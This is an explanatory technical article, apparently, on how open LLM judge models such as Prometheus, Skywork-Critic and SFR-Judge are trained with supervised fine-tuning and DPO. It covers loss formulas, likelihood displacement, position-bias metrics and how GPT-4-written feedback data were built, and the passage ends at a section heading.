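# Training open judge models with DPO and supervised fine-tuning: Prometheus, Skywork-Critic and SFR-Judge

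## What a trained judge model is and how it is scored

A judge model is a language model trained to assess the answers of other language models. It takes in a question with one or two answers, usually writes a short critique, and then gives a score, a choice between the answers, or a yes or no. Developers use judge models to compare chatbots on more questions than people could read. They also use the judge's scores to decide which of a model's answers to encourage in further training, as Salesforce's *Accelerating Your Model Evaluation and Fine-tuning with SFR-Judge* describes.

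Prometheus, Skywork-Critic and SFR-Judge are open families of judge models trained on different kinds of data. Prometheus, from researchers at KAIST, NAVER and other institutions, was trained on feedback written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Skywork-Critic was trained on a small curated set of answer pairs, each with a label for the better answer. Both used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which only raises the probability of outputs given as correct. SFR-Judge, from Salesforce AI Research, was trained on correct and incorrect judgements of the same input. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. Comparing the families can help show what DPO adds to SFT and how much a judge picks up from the model that wrote its training feedback.

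### Why developers train judges

The simplest judge is a large proprietary model with a good prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, gave three reasons not to rely on a closed model such as GPT-4 as a judge. Outsiders cannot inspect it. Its owner can change the version behind the interface, which makes earlier evaluations impossible to reproduce. It also costs money, and they estimated that using GPT-4 to evaluate four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000 at 2023 prices. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, added that a judge run on one's own machines sends no data to an outside company.

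Bias is another reason to train a judge, though a weaker one than it first appears. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in other words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each wrongly preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did, but the team had too little data to call this self-preference. A developer who controls the training data can try to remove such biases, but training a judge is not enough by itself to remove them. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the SFR-Judge paper, reports accuracy on EvalBiasBench, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs. The prompted GPT-4o scored 76.25%. Among the trained judges, the 8-billion-parameter versions of SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic both scored 85%, while the 7-billion-parameter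 Prometheus 2 scored just 40%.

### What goes in and what comes out

A judge's input, x, contains the instruction given to the assessed model, the assessment criteria, one or two answers, and sometimes a reference answer. Its output, y, is a judgement made up of a critique and a verdict, though some judges, including Skywork-Critic, give only the verdict.

The criteria can be as loose as "pick the more helpful answer" or as specific as a rubric. In the first Prometheus, a rubric describes one quality and the requirements for each score from 1 to 5. The reference answer is one that would score a 5. The judge can compare the response with it instead of solving the problem itself.

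Judges perform three tasks. The examples below are invented.

| Task | Input | Critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Instruction: explain photosynthesis to a seven-year-old. Criterion: would the child follow it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully)? Answer: "Chlorophyll turns photons into chemical energy." | Correct, but a young child will know neither "chlorophyll" nor "photons". | 2 |
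| Pairwise comparison | Instruction: name the capital of Australia. Answer A: "Canberra." Answer B: "Sydney, a harbour city famous for its opera house." | A is right. B has more detail but names the wrong city. | A |
| Yes/no classification | Document: "The shop opens at nine on weekdays." Claim: "The shop opens at nine on Saturdays." Does the document support the claim? | The document gives no Saturday hours. | No |

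Pairwise comparison gives the judge another answer to measure against, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models need 45 comparisons per question, while single rating needs only ten scores. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that a single score may miss a subtle difference between two answers, and that absolute scores tend to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

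*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) presents a judge that does both of these tasks, with custom criteria in each. SFR-Judge covers all three tasks, while Skywork-Critic does only pairwise comparison.

### Two kinds of preference data

"Preference data" can mean two things in this literature. An *answer pair* is two answers to one prompt, with a label from people or models marking the better one. A *judgement pair* is two judgements of the same input, one with the correct verdict and one with an incorrect verdict. Training a judge with DPO requires judgement pairs.

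The Australian example starts as an answer pair, "Canberra" against "Sydney", with the label A. To train a pairwise judge, the instruction and the two answers together become the input x, and the label becomes the verdict the judge should reach. This is enough to train a judge that outputs only a letter.

To get critiques as well, the developer gives x to a teacher, a model whose judgements serve as training material, and samples several outputs. Suppose one output contains the critique that Canberra is the capital and ends with A, while another contains praise for the extra detail about the opera house and ends with B. The label is A, so the first judgement is correct (y⁺) and the second is incorrect (y⁻). SFT trains the judge on x with y⁺, while DPO uses x with both judgements to train the judge to favour y⁺ over y⁻.

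The answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" are always part of the model's input. DPO changes the probability of the *judgements*, so this training doesn't directly teach the model to say "Canberra". A developer could also use the same answer pair to train an ordinary chatbot with DPO, where the two answers would be the preferred and rejected outputs. Much of the confusion probably arises because the same pair can be used in both ways.

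### The general training pipeline

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual four-step procedure for judges that write critiques.

1. Collect inputs with known correct verdicts. The labels may come from human annotators, from another model, or from questions with checkable answers.
2. Sample several judgements of each input from a teacher.
3. Compare each verdict with the label and sort the judgements into correct and incorrect.
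4. Train the judge, on the correct judgements for SFT or on judgement pairs for DPO.

Rejection sampling keeps only the sampled judgements whose verdict matches the label. DPO can use the incorrect ones too, but it needs the teacher to produce at least one correct and one incorrect judgement for each input. Singh and colleagues dropped every input that lacked either kind, so that their SFT and DPO judges would train on the same inputs. This filter also changes the mix of examples, because it removes inputs that the teacher judged correctly in every sample or incorrectly in every sample.

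Step 3 checks only the verdict, so a critique can misread both answers and still enter the training set as a good example if it ends with the right letter. The SFR-Judge developers say they did not check whether their teacher's critiques were consistent with its verdicts. They tested the finished judges' critiques separately and found them largely factual, which suggests that the unchecked critiques did limited damage in their case.

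Not every judge follows all four steps. Skywork-Critic trains directly on the labels, so it needs no sampled critiques. For Prometheus, GPT-4 wrote answers and feedback to fit a score chosen in advance. PandaLM had no independent labels for its training set, so its developers discarded GPT-3.5's judgements when swapping the two answers changed the verdict. This removes some unstable judgements, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the teacher makes in both orders.

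### How a judge differs from a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model compares answers without writing anything. It gives each answer a number, and the answer with the higher number wins. Because it scores each answer separately, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, the order of the two answers can't affect the result. It is also faster than a judge that writes a critique. Wang and colleagues, in the SFR-Judge paper, consider the extra time negligible when the judge is helping to train another model but important when it must rank answers while a user waits, and SFR-Judge can skip the critique in that setting. But a critique gives reasons that a person can read and that a developer can use to revise the answer. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, trained both kinds of model on the same answer pairs.

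### Accuracy, consistency and correlation

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label. It can be misleading for pairwise comparisons because many judges favour whichever answer comes first or, less often, second. Evaluators therefore run each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time.

Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. It says nothing about whether the choice is right. Consistent accuracy is stricter and counts a pair only if the judge picks the better answer both times. Singh and colleagues define it as

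$$\text{consistent accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat V(x) = V^*(x) \;\text{and}\; \hat V(\bar x) = V^*(\bar x)\right]$$

where P is the set of test pairs, x̄ is the input x with the answers swapped, V̂ is the judge's verdict and V* is the correct one. The term in brackets counts 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Take four invented pairs. In each, answer P is better than answer Q.

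| Pair | Choice when P comes first | Choice when Q comes first | Same choice? | Right both times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | yes | yes |
| 2 | P | Q | no | no |
| 3 | P | Q | no | no |
| 4 | Q | Q | yes | no |

An evaluator who runs only the first order sees three correct verdicts out of four, an accuracy of 75%. Consistency is 50%, because in pairs 2 and 3 the judge chose whichever answer came first. Consistent accuracy is 25%, because in pair 4 the judge chose the wrong answer in both orders. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would also average 25% consistent accuracy.

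On pairwise benchmarks other than RewardBench, the SFR-Judge developers tested both response orders and reported the higher of the two accuracies. The invented judge above would score 75% under this rule. The SFR-Judge models have an average consistency of 89% to 91% on those benchmarks, so their reported average accuracy can exceed their consistent accuracy by at most about 11 percentage points. For GPT-4o, whose consistency was 79.6%, the difference could be as large as 20 points.

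Consistency also depends on the test pairs. Zheng and colleagues measured 65% for GPT-4 on pairs of very similar answers, both sampled from GPT-3.5. That figure isn't comparable with results on ordinary benchmarks, where one answer is often clearly better.

For single ratings, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores, s, and a set of reference scores, h:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

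Here a bar marks an average. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. If people give four answers the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though the judge never matches a human score. In many tests of Prometheus the reference scores come from GPT-4, so a high correlation there shows that the judge imitates GPT-4 well, but not necessarily that it agrees with people.

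Four benchmarks recur in the work on these judges:

- *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a judge or reward model picks the better of two answers to prompts on chat, reasoning and safety.
- Feedback Bench tests whether a judge's scores from 1 to 5, given a detailed rubric, track GPT-4's.
- Preference Bench tests pairwise choices under specific criteria, on pairs made from the answers in Feedback Bench.
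- EvalBiasBench tests whether a judge resists six kinds of misleading appeal, such as length or false precision, in 80 hand-checked cases.

Feedback Bench and Preference Bench are in-domain tests for Prometheus because its developers built them in the same way as its training data. SFR-Judge also trained partly on Prometheus data, so for both families a good score on either benchmark is weak evidence of general skill. EvalBiasBench does not cover the effect of answer order, which evaluators measure through consistency. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to RewardBench and reports that models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

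### From prompted judges to reinforcement learning

In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues published their study of GPT-4 as a prompted judge. PandaLM, which was fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA on 300,000 filtered judgements by GPT-3.5, appeared the same month. Auto-J and the first Prometheus followed later that year, both using critiques from GPT-4. In 2024 Prometheus 2 added pairwise comparison, and Skywork-Critic showed how well a judge could perform when trained on a small curated dataset. Several projects also began training judges with DPO that year, including Self-taught Evaluator, Con-J and SFR-Judge.

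By 2025 some developers had turned to reinforcement learning, in which the judge generates its own judgements during training and earns a reward when the verdict is correct. Singh and colleagues cite J1 and J4R as examples. This method needs inputs and correct verdicts but no critiques from a teacher. Work on the earlier approaches also continued. *FairJudge* (2026) lists M-Prometheus, a multilingual suite from 2025, among recent judges that work from explicit rubrics, and Singh and colleagues trained judges for their 2026 study using SFT, DPO and a combination of the two.

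## What supervised fine-tuning and DPO each teach a judge

SFT and DPO can start from the same sampled judgements, but only DPO uses the incorrect ones. This lets DPO train the judge against those errors, but it can also reach a low loss while making the correct judgements less likely.

### The supervised loss

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole judgement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to lower a number called the loss. For a correct judgement y⁺ of an input x, the SFT loss is

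$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x,\, y^+_{<t})$$

Here π_θ(y⁺ | x) is the probability the model gives to the judgement, |y⁺| is its number of tokens, y⁺_t is token number t, and y⁺_{<t} are the tokens before it. The logarithms are natural, so a token the model predicts with certainty adds 0 to the loss, and one it gives a probability of 50% adds 0.693. Developers often divide the sum by |y⁺| so that long judgements don't count for more than short ones. The incorrect judgement, y⁻, doesn't appear in the formula.

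### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to simplify a two-stage procedure. Developers would first train a reward model on human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to steer a language model towards outputs with a high reward, r(x, y). To stop the model from drifting too far, they subtracted a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, π_ref. A positive number, β, set the size of the penalty. The best possible solution to this problem, π*, multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by e raised to the power r(x, y)/β. It then divides by a number, Z(x), that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the language model:

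$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one output beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) turns any number into a probability. Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels, and no separate reward model is necessary. For a judgement pair, the result is

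$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

Training averages this over all pairs. Each of the two inner logarithms is a log-ratio, which is 0 if the judgement is as probable as under the reference model, positive if it is more probable, and negative if it is less probable.

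Each DPO training step pushes the log-probability of the correct judgement up and that of the incorrect one down, with equal weight. The weight is β times a number between 0 and 1, which is one half at the start, close to 1 when the model has moved towards the incorrect judgement, and close to 0 once the correct judgement is far ahead. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

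The reference model is usually a copy of the judge from just before DPO begins. It makes the loss depend on changes in probability instead of raw probabilities. Suppose a long correct critique starts with a log-probability of −150 and a short incorrect one starts with −100. Without a reference model, the loss would stay high until training closed the gap of 50, most of which comes from length. With a reference model, both critiques start with a log-ratio of 0, so the initial gap doesn't affect the loss.

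β sets how large a gap between the log-ratios the loss calls for. A loss of 0.313 takes a gap of 2 when β is 0.5, a gap of 10 when β is 0.1, and a gap of 100 when β is 0.01. A low β therefore lets the judge move further from its starting point. Wang and colleagues used this when they adapted the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge to answers based on supplied documents. They tried values from 0.01 to 0.7, and the lowest gave the most specialised judge, with a small loss in general accuracy. But β is not a hard limit on drift. If the correct judgement wins every comparison, as it does in judge training, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The learning rate and the length of training then also affect how far the judge moves.

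The SFR-Judge paper prints this loss without the two inner logarithms, leaving the bare ratios π_θ/π_ref in its DPO term. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Wang and colleagues say they follow *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which includes the logarithms. *FairJudge* also uses the standard form for judgement pairs. The printed version would make little sense for learning from incorrect judgements, because a bare ratio starts at 1 and can't fall below 0. With β = 0.1, reducing the incorrect judgement's probability to zero would only lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.644.

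### Two outcomes with the same loss

Take one judgement pair and set β to 0.1. The table shows the start of training and two invented outcomes.

| | Log-ratio of correct judgement | Log-ratio of incorrect judgement | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome 1 | +2 | −8 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Outcome 2 | −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.313 |

In outcome 1, the correct judgement has become about 7 times more likely, since e² ≈ 7.4. In outcome 2, it has become about 150 times less likely, since e⁵ ≈ 148. The loss is the same in both because it depends only on the gap, and in outcome 2 the probability of the incorrect judgement has fallen even further.

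A 150-fold drop in probability may be less serious than it sounds. Over a judgement of 201 tokens, it amounts to each token becoming about 2.5% less probable. There are also many ways to word a sound critique, so one wording can lose probability to another that is just as good. The effect on the judge depends on where the lost probability goes, which the DPO loss does not control. It could go to a better critique, to a critique with the wrong verdict, or to text with no verdict.

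### Why correct outputs can become less likely

This happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those outputs are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask a model to say in one word whether it agrees with a statement. They first trained each model with SFT on the preferred words, then with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but here harmless variants such as lower-case "yes" became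 more likely.

The cause is how the network represents words. It turns the input into a list of numbers, h, and holds another list, w(y), for each token y. A token's score is the dot product of the two lists, and a higher score means a higher probability. A DPO step on one-token outputs moves h in the direction w(y⁺) − w(y⁻), where y⁺ is the preferred token and y⁻ is the rejected one.

An invented case with two numbers per word shows the effect. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0), so that the first number stands for negation. To favour "No" over "Never", the step moves h by (1, 0) − (1.2, 1) = (−0.2, −1). The score of "Never" then falls by 1.24, which is what the developer wanted. But the score of "No" also falls, by 0.2, and that of "Yes" rises by 0.2. "Never" is the stronger negation, so moving away from it also means moving away from negation. (Training changes the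 words' own lists as well, which this example leaves out.)

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues found that displacement was worse when the network's internal representations of the two outputs were more alike. *Smaug*, a 2024 method discussed in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), started from the related observation that DPO can reduce accuracy when the two outputs differ by only small edits. Judgement pairs seem exposed to this problem because two critiques by the same teacher of the same answers often share their format and much of their wording, and two bare verdicts may differ by a single letter. Razin and colleagues tested chat and safety data rather than judges, so their figures don't measure the size of the effect for judgement pairs.

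*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of preferred and rejected outputs also fell on test data. A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) implies that a correct judgement should always become more likely, because it always wins and DPO raises the probability of an output whose true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance implied by the current model. But the same theorem implies that DPO doesn't change the probability of outputs outside the training pairs, whereas in the experiments by Razin and colleagues some of those outputs gained the most.

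### Adding an SFT term

One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the correct judgement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT+DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{|y^+|}$$

The added term, weighted by α, breaks the tie in the table above. With α = 1 and a judgement of 201 tokens, the loss is about 0.035 higher for outcome 2 than for outcome 1, because the correct judgement's log-probability is 7 lower and 7/201 ≈ 0.035.

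Pang and colleagues tested this loss on school mathematics problems. They sampled worked solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat, paired correct ones with incorrect ones, and compared training methods after one round. Accuracy was 61.8% with DPO alone, 65.2% with SFT on the correct solutions, and 73.1% with the combined loss. The correct solutions became less probable during training with DPO alone, but more probable with the combined loss. Running SFT before DPO reached only 60.3%, so the SFT term had to be present *during* DPO. Worked solutions resemble judgements in that both contain long reasoning followed by a short, checkable answer. However, the experiment covered only one model and one kind of problem, and it did not train a judge.

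Wang and colleagues give another reason to use the combined loss for judges. Plain DPO suits data in which the preferred output may be poor even though it is the better of the two. They argue that a judgement with the right verdict is close to an ideal answer, so it makes sense to raise its probability outright. This argument is stronger for the verdict than for the critique, because they did not check the critiques.

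However, "SFT+DPO" can describe very different mixtures. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the Con-J judge, gives the SFT term a weight of one millionth. The printed formula in the SFR-Judge paper divides the SFT term by the combined length of the input and output, whereas Pang and colleagues divide it by the output length alone. The table compares the SFT term's weight on each token of a correct judgement, assuming β = 0.1, a judgement of 201 tokens and an input of 1,500 tokens. Under these assumptions, the DPO weight on each token is 0.05 at the start of training.

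| Loss | SFT weight per token | DPO weight at the start, relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, α = 1 | 0.005 | 10 times larger |
| SFR-Judge, as printed | 0.0006 | 85 times larger |
| Con-J, α = 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 50,000 times larger |

Con-J's training is close to plain DPO on these figures, at least until the gap becomes large. If SFR-Judge's code used the divisor printed in the paper, its SFT term was also fairly weak, and even weaker for long inputs.

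As the gap between the log-ratios grows during training, the DPO weight shrinks while the SFT weight stays fixed. With the settings of Pang and colleagues, the two weights become equal at a gap of about 30. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues from this that an α large enough to correct DPO fully will also let the SFT term dominate the updates, which raises the risk of overfitting. In a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar outputs prevented this drop better than adding an SFT term did.

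### One verdict after hundreds of tokens

Users and benchmarks score a judge on its verdict, which may be a single token at the end of a long critique. Wang and colleagues argue that the other tokens dilute the training signal for the verdict. Chatbots mostly don't have this problem.

If a critique has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict gets 1/201, or about 0.5%, of the weight in an SFT loss averaged over the output. If the critique tokens have an average loss of 0.5, the loss for the whole output is about 0.50. Raising the probability of the target verdict from 50% to 99% would lower that by only 0.003. Matching the teacher's phrasing slightly better could lower it more. The share of tokens is only a rough guide to the strength of the signal, though, because tokens that the model already predicts with confidence produce almost no gradient.

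In a verdict-only example, the target is just the letter, so the verdict has all the weight. If one example in five is verdict-only and the code weights each example equally, the average weight on the verdict rises from 0.5% to about 20%. If the code averages over all the tokens in a batch, the verdicts make up only about 0.6% of the total, because the long critiques supply nearly all the tokens. SFR-Judge's printed divisor, which counts input tokens, would also remove most of the benefit from its SFT term. With a 1,500-token input, the verdict's weight would be 1/1,501 without a critique and 1/1,701 with one.

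The change is sharper in the DPO term, which sums log-ratios over all the tokens. For a pair of 201-token judgements, a gap of 10 between the two sums can come from tiny changes in the probabilities of about 400 tokens. Much of the gap will probably come from the critiques, because after a critique that faults answer B for naming the wrong city, the verdict A is nearly certain and there is little left to learn at that token. A verdict-only pair has to produce the entire gap with one token on each side. If A and B start out equally likely, a gap of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the correct letter. Verdict-only pairs therefore give a direct signal, but they may make the judge overconfident.

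SFR-Judge includes such pairs alongside its critiques. *J4R* (2025) uses them in its DPO baseline for a different purpose, to avoid discarding inputs on which all 20 of the teacher's sampled judgements agreed.

### The argument for learning from incorrect judgements

Wang and colleagues object that SFT trains a model to mimic correct examples without ever showing it incorrect ones. Spelled out, the argument for DPO has four premises:

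1. A judge must give different verdicts on inputs that may look very similar.
2. Correct and incorrect judgements share much of their wording.
3. When SFT makes correct judgements more probable, incorrect judgements with similar wording become more probable too.
4. DPO pushes the incorrect judgements down, so what the two have in common tends to cancel and the differences remain.

If all four hold, DPO should produce a more accurate judge than SFT from the same inputs.

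Ye and colleagues give an example of the shared wording. A judge may correctly write that answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better. For another input, the same sentence with the numbers swapped may be correct. Under SFT, the model could learn the sentence pattern well without learning when each version applies.

Pang and colleagues found direct evidence for the spillover in premise 3, though in mathematics. When they trained on correct solutions only, incorrect solutions also became more probable, and their probability ended up close to that of the correct ones. Training with the combined loss separated the two. They suggest this separation may explain the combined loss's higher accuracy, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

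For a judge that writes only a verdict, the argument largely fails. Suppose the model puts all its probability on A and B, and let d be the log of the odds in favour of the correct letter. The two losses are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d - d_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where d_ref is the same log-odds under the reference model. Raising the probability of A necessarily lowers that of B, so SFT already trains against the wrong verdict without ever seeing it as an example. The losses differ only in the factor β and in where they start counting. Skywork-Critic, which uses SFT on bare verdicts, therefore gives up much less by leaving out DPO than a judge with critiques would.

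DPO does add something when the training data includes critiques. SFT trains the verdict only after correct critiques, while DPO can also make the judge less likely to start a mistaken line of reasoning. This is most useful when the mistakes are ones the judge itself would make. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) therefore trained a judge with SFT, sampled several new judgements from it, and used its correct and incorrect outputs for DPO. It focused on questions where GPT-4o's answers had not been both consistent and correct, because SFT on GPT-4o's correct judgements would have helped little there.

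### The argument against it

SFT uses the labels, since rejection sampling removes judgements with the wrong verdict before training. In a pairwise comparison, the label also determines which verdict is wrong, so the only extra information DPO gets is the text of the failed critiques. How useful that text is depends on what it contains.

If the incorrect critiques contain a misread fact or a skipped criterion, that difference is worth learning. But DPO will use any regular difference between the preferred and rejected judgements, even one unrelated to judging. In *FairJudge*, the preferred judgements come from a stronger teacher and the rejected ones from the current judge or a weaker one, so a model could lower the loss by writing more like the teacher, even where its verdict was already right. Sampling both judgements from the same model, as Wang et al. and Ye et al. do for critiques, removes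 most of this difference in style.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* argues that DPO inherently depends on length, even when the labels are unbiased. In an invented example for a judge, the correct judgement has 200 tokens, the incorrect one has 250, and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.04. The log-ratios become −8 and −10. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, although the model has learned nothing about the answers and the correct judgement is now about 3,000 times less likely.

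Uneven labels would create another shortcut. If A were the correct verdict in most pairs, a judge could lower its loss just by favouring A. Wang and colleagues balanced the labels to prevent this, as did J4R. Balancing the length and style of the critiques is harder, because there is no single label to count.

### What the experiments should find

These arguments lead to different predictions about judges trained on the same inputs.

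- If incorrect critiques teach the judge something useful, DPO should beat SFT on the same correct judgements. The advantage should be larger for judges that write critiques than for those that give only a verdict.
- If falling probabilities do real harm, SFT+DPO should beat DPO alone. Should the two perform equally well, the displaced probability is probably going to other sound judgements, or the SFT term is too weak to matter.
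- If long critiques drown out the verdict, adding verdict-only examples should improve accuracy even when the judge writes a critique at test time. It should help SFT as well as DPO, since both have the problem.
- If DPO mostly picks up surface differences, its advantage should shrink when both judgements come from the same model and have similar lengths. It should also shrink on answers unlike those in the training data.

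## How Prometheus was trained on feedback written by GPT-4

All versions of Prometheus were trained with SFT and differ mainly in their data and base model. For the first version, GPT-4 wrote nearly all the training material, including the questions and the answers that the judge would assess.

### Building the Feedback Collection

Kim and colleagues built the first training set, the Feedback Collection, in four steps.

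1. The researchers wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand, each on a quality they considered important in a chatbot's answers.
2. They showed GPT-4 four of these rubrics at a time, asked it to invent a new one, and then had it paraphrase the result. After ten rounds they had 1,000 rubrics.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that call for the quality in question. With each instruction it also wrote a reference answer worth a 5. This produced 20,000 instructions.
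4. For each instruction and each score from 1 to 5, GPT-4 wrote an answer that should earn that score, followed by a critique explaining why. This produced 100,000 judgements, 20,000 for each score.

In step 4, GPT-4 was therefore given the score before it wrote the answer, along with the rubric and the reference answer. It had to write an answer with as many sentences as the reference, and a critique whose last sentence states the overall score. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to generate every component at once in early trials, the answers and critiques were very similar across the five scores.

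Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, reused the 1,000 rubrics for a multilingual judge and printed one of them in full. It asks whether an answer takes account of people with different abilities, backgrounds and experiences. In paraphrase, its levels are:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Shuts some groups out and may alienate them |
| 2 | Includes other perspectives now and then, but not enough |
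| 3 | Tries to be inclusive but misses some groups |
| 4 | Mostly inclusive, with only small gaps |
| 5 | Takes full account of a wide range of people |

Their example applies this rubric to a request, written in French, for a three-day town festival that everyone can enjoy. The answer includes free shuttle buses, discounts for students and older people, and signs in several languages. The critique praises all this but gives the answer a 4 because it has too little detail on visitors who are disabled or neurodivergent. The reference answer lists wheelchair ramps, sign-language interpreters and quiet areas, so a judge can find the gap by comparing the two answers.

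### What it means to fix the score first

Fixing the score in advance made the data easy to balance. Answers at every level are about 200 tokens long, so the judge can't learn that longer answers deserve higher scores. Kim and colleagues also trained a comparison model on FLASK, an older set of scored chatbot answers. But so many of its scores were 5 that balancing them left only 30,000 of the 67,500 examples.

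The drawback is that each label is the score GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answer, and no one checked whether the answer deserved that score. When GPT-4 later scored the answers in Feedback Bench, a test set made in the same way, its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the intended ones. Randomness probably explains only part of the mismatch, because repeated scores by the same version of GPT-4 had correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 on Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, two sets of ordinary chatbot answers.

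The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus scored 0.86 on Feedback Bench, well above GPT-4. Kim and colleagues attribute this to training on very similar data. The judge may have learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes when asked for a mediocre answer, which would help less with answers that are mediocre for other reasons.

### Training the first Prometheus

The base models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2-Chat. The input always included a rubric and a reference answer, and a fixed marker separated the critique from the score. The developers computed the loss only on the critique and score, and found that the judge performed poorly if they also trained it to predict the input.

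In this format, the critique's last sentence already contains the score, and the digit after the marker copies it. The earlier digit therefore determines the verdict, but it is still only one token among a few hundred.

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter judge several times, leaving out a different component each time. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each version's scores and the intended scores on Feedback Bench, and between its scores and GPT-4's on Vicuna Bench.

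| Training data | Feedback Bench, rubrics seen in training | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No critique | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer lowered performance the most on every test. Removing the rubric made little difference when the judge had been trained on that rubric, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote each instruction to suit its rubric, so the instruction already reveals the criterion. With unfamiliar rubrics or instructions, removing the rubric lowered performance by 0.10.

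Training the judge without written critiques lowered its performance by 0.17 to 0.19 on Feedback Bench but by only 0.04 on Vicuna Bench. Much of what the critiques taught was apparently specific to data like Feedback Bench's, although Vicuna Bench has just 80 prompts and each result comes from a single model.

The developers also argue that a judge needs to see many different rubrics. Their comparison model, trained on FLASK's 12 general rubrics, scored 0.454 on Feedback Bench with new rubrics, while a Prometheus model of the same size scored 0.860. But the comparison model was also trained on less than a third as many examples, from a different source, and it scored higher than Prometheus on held-out FLASK data, 0.517 to 0.467. These results support training a judge on data similar to the test data more strongly than they support using many rubrics.

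### How well the first version did

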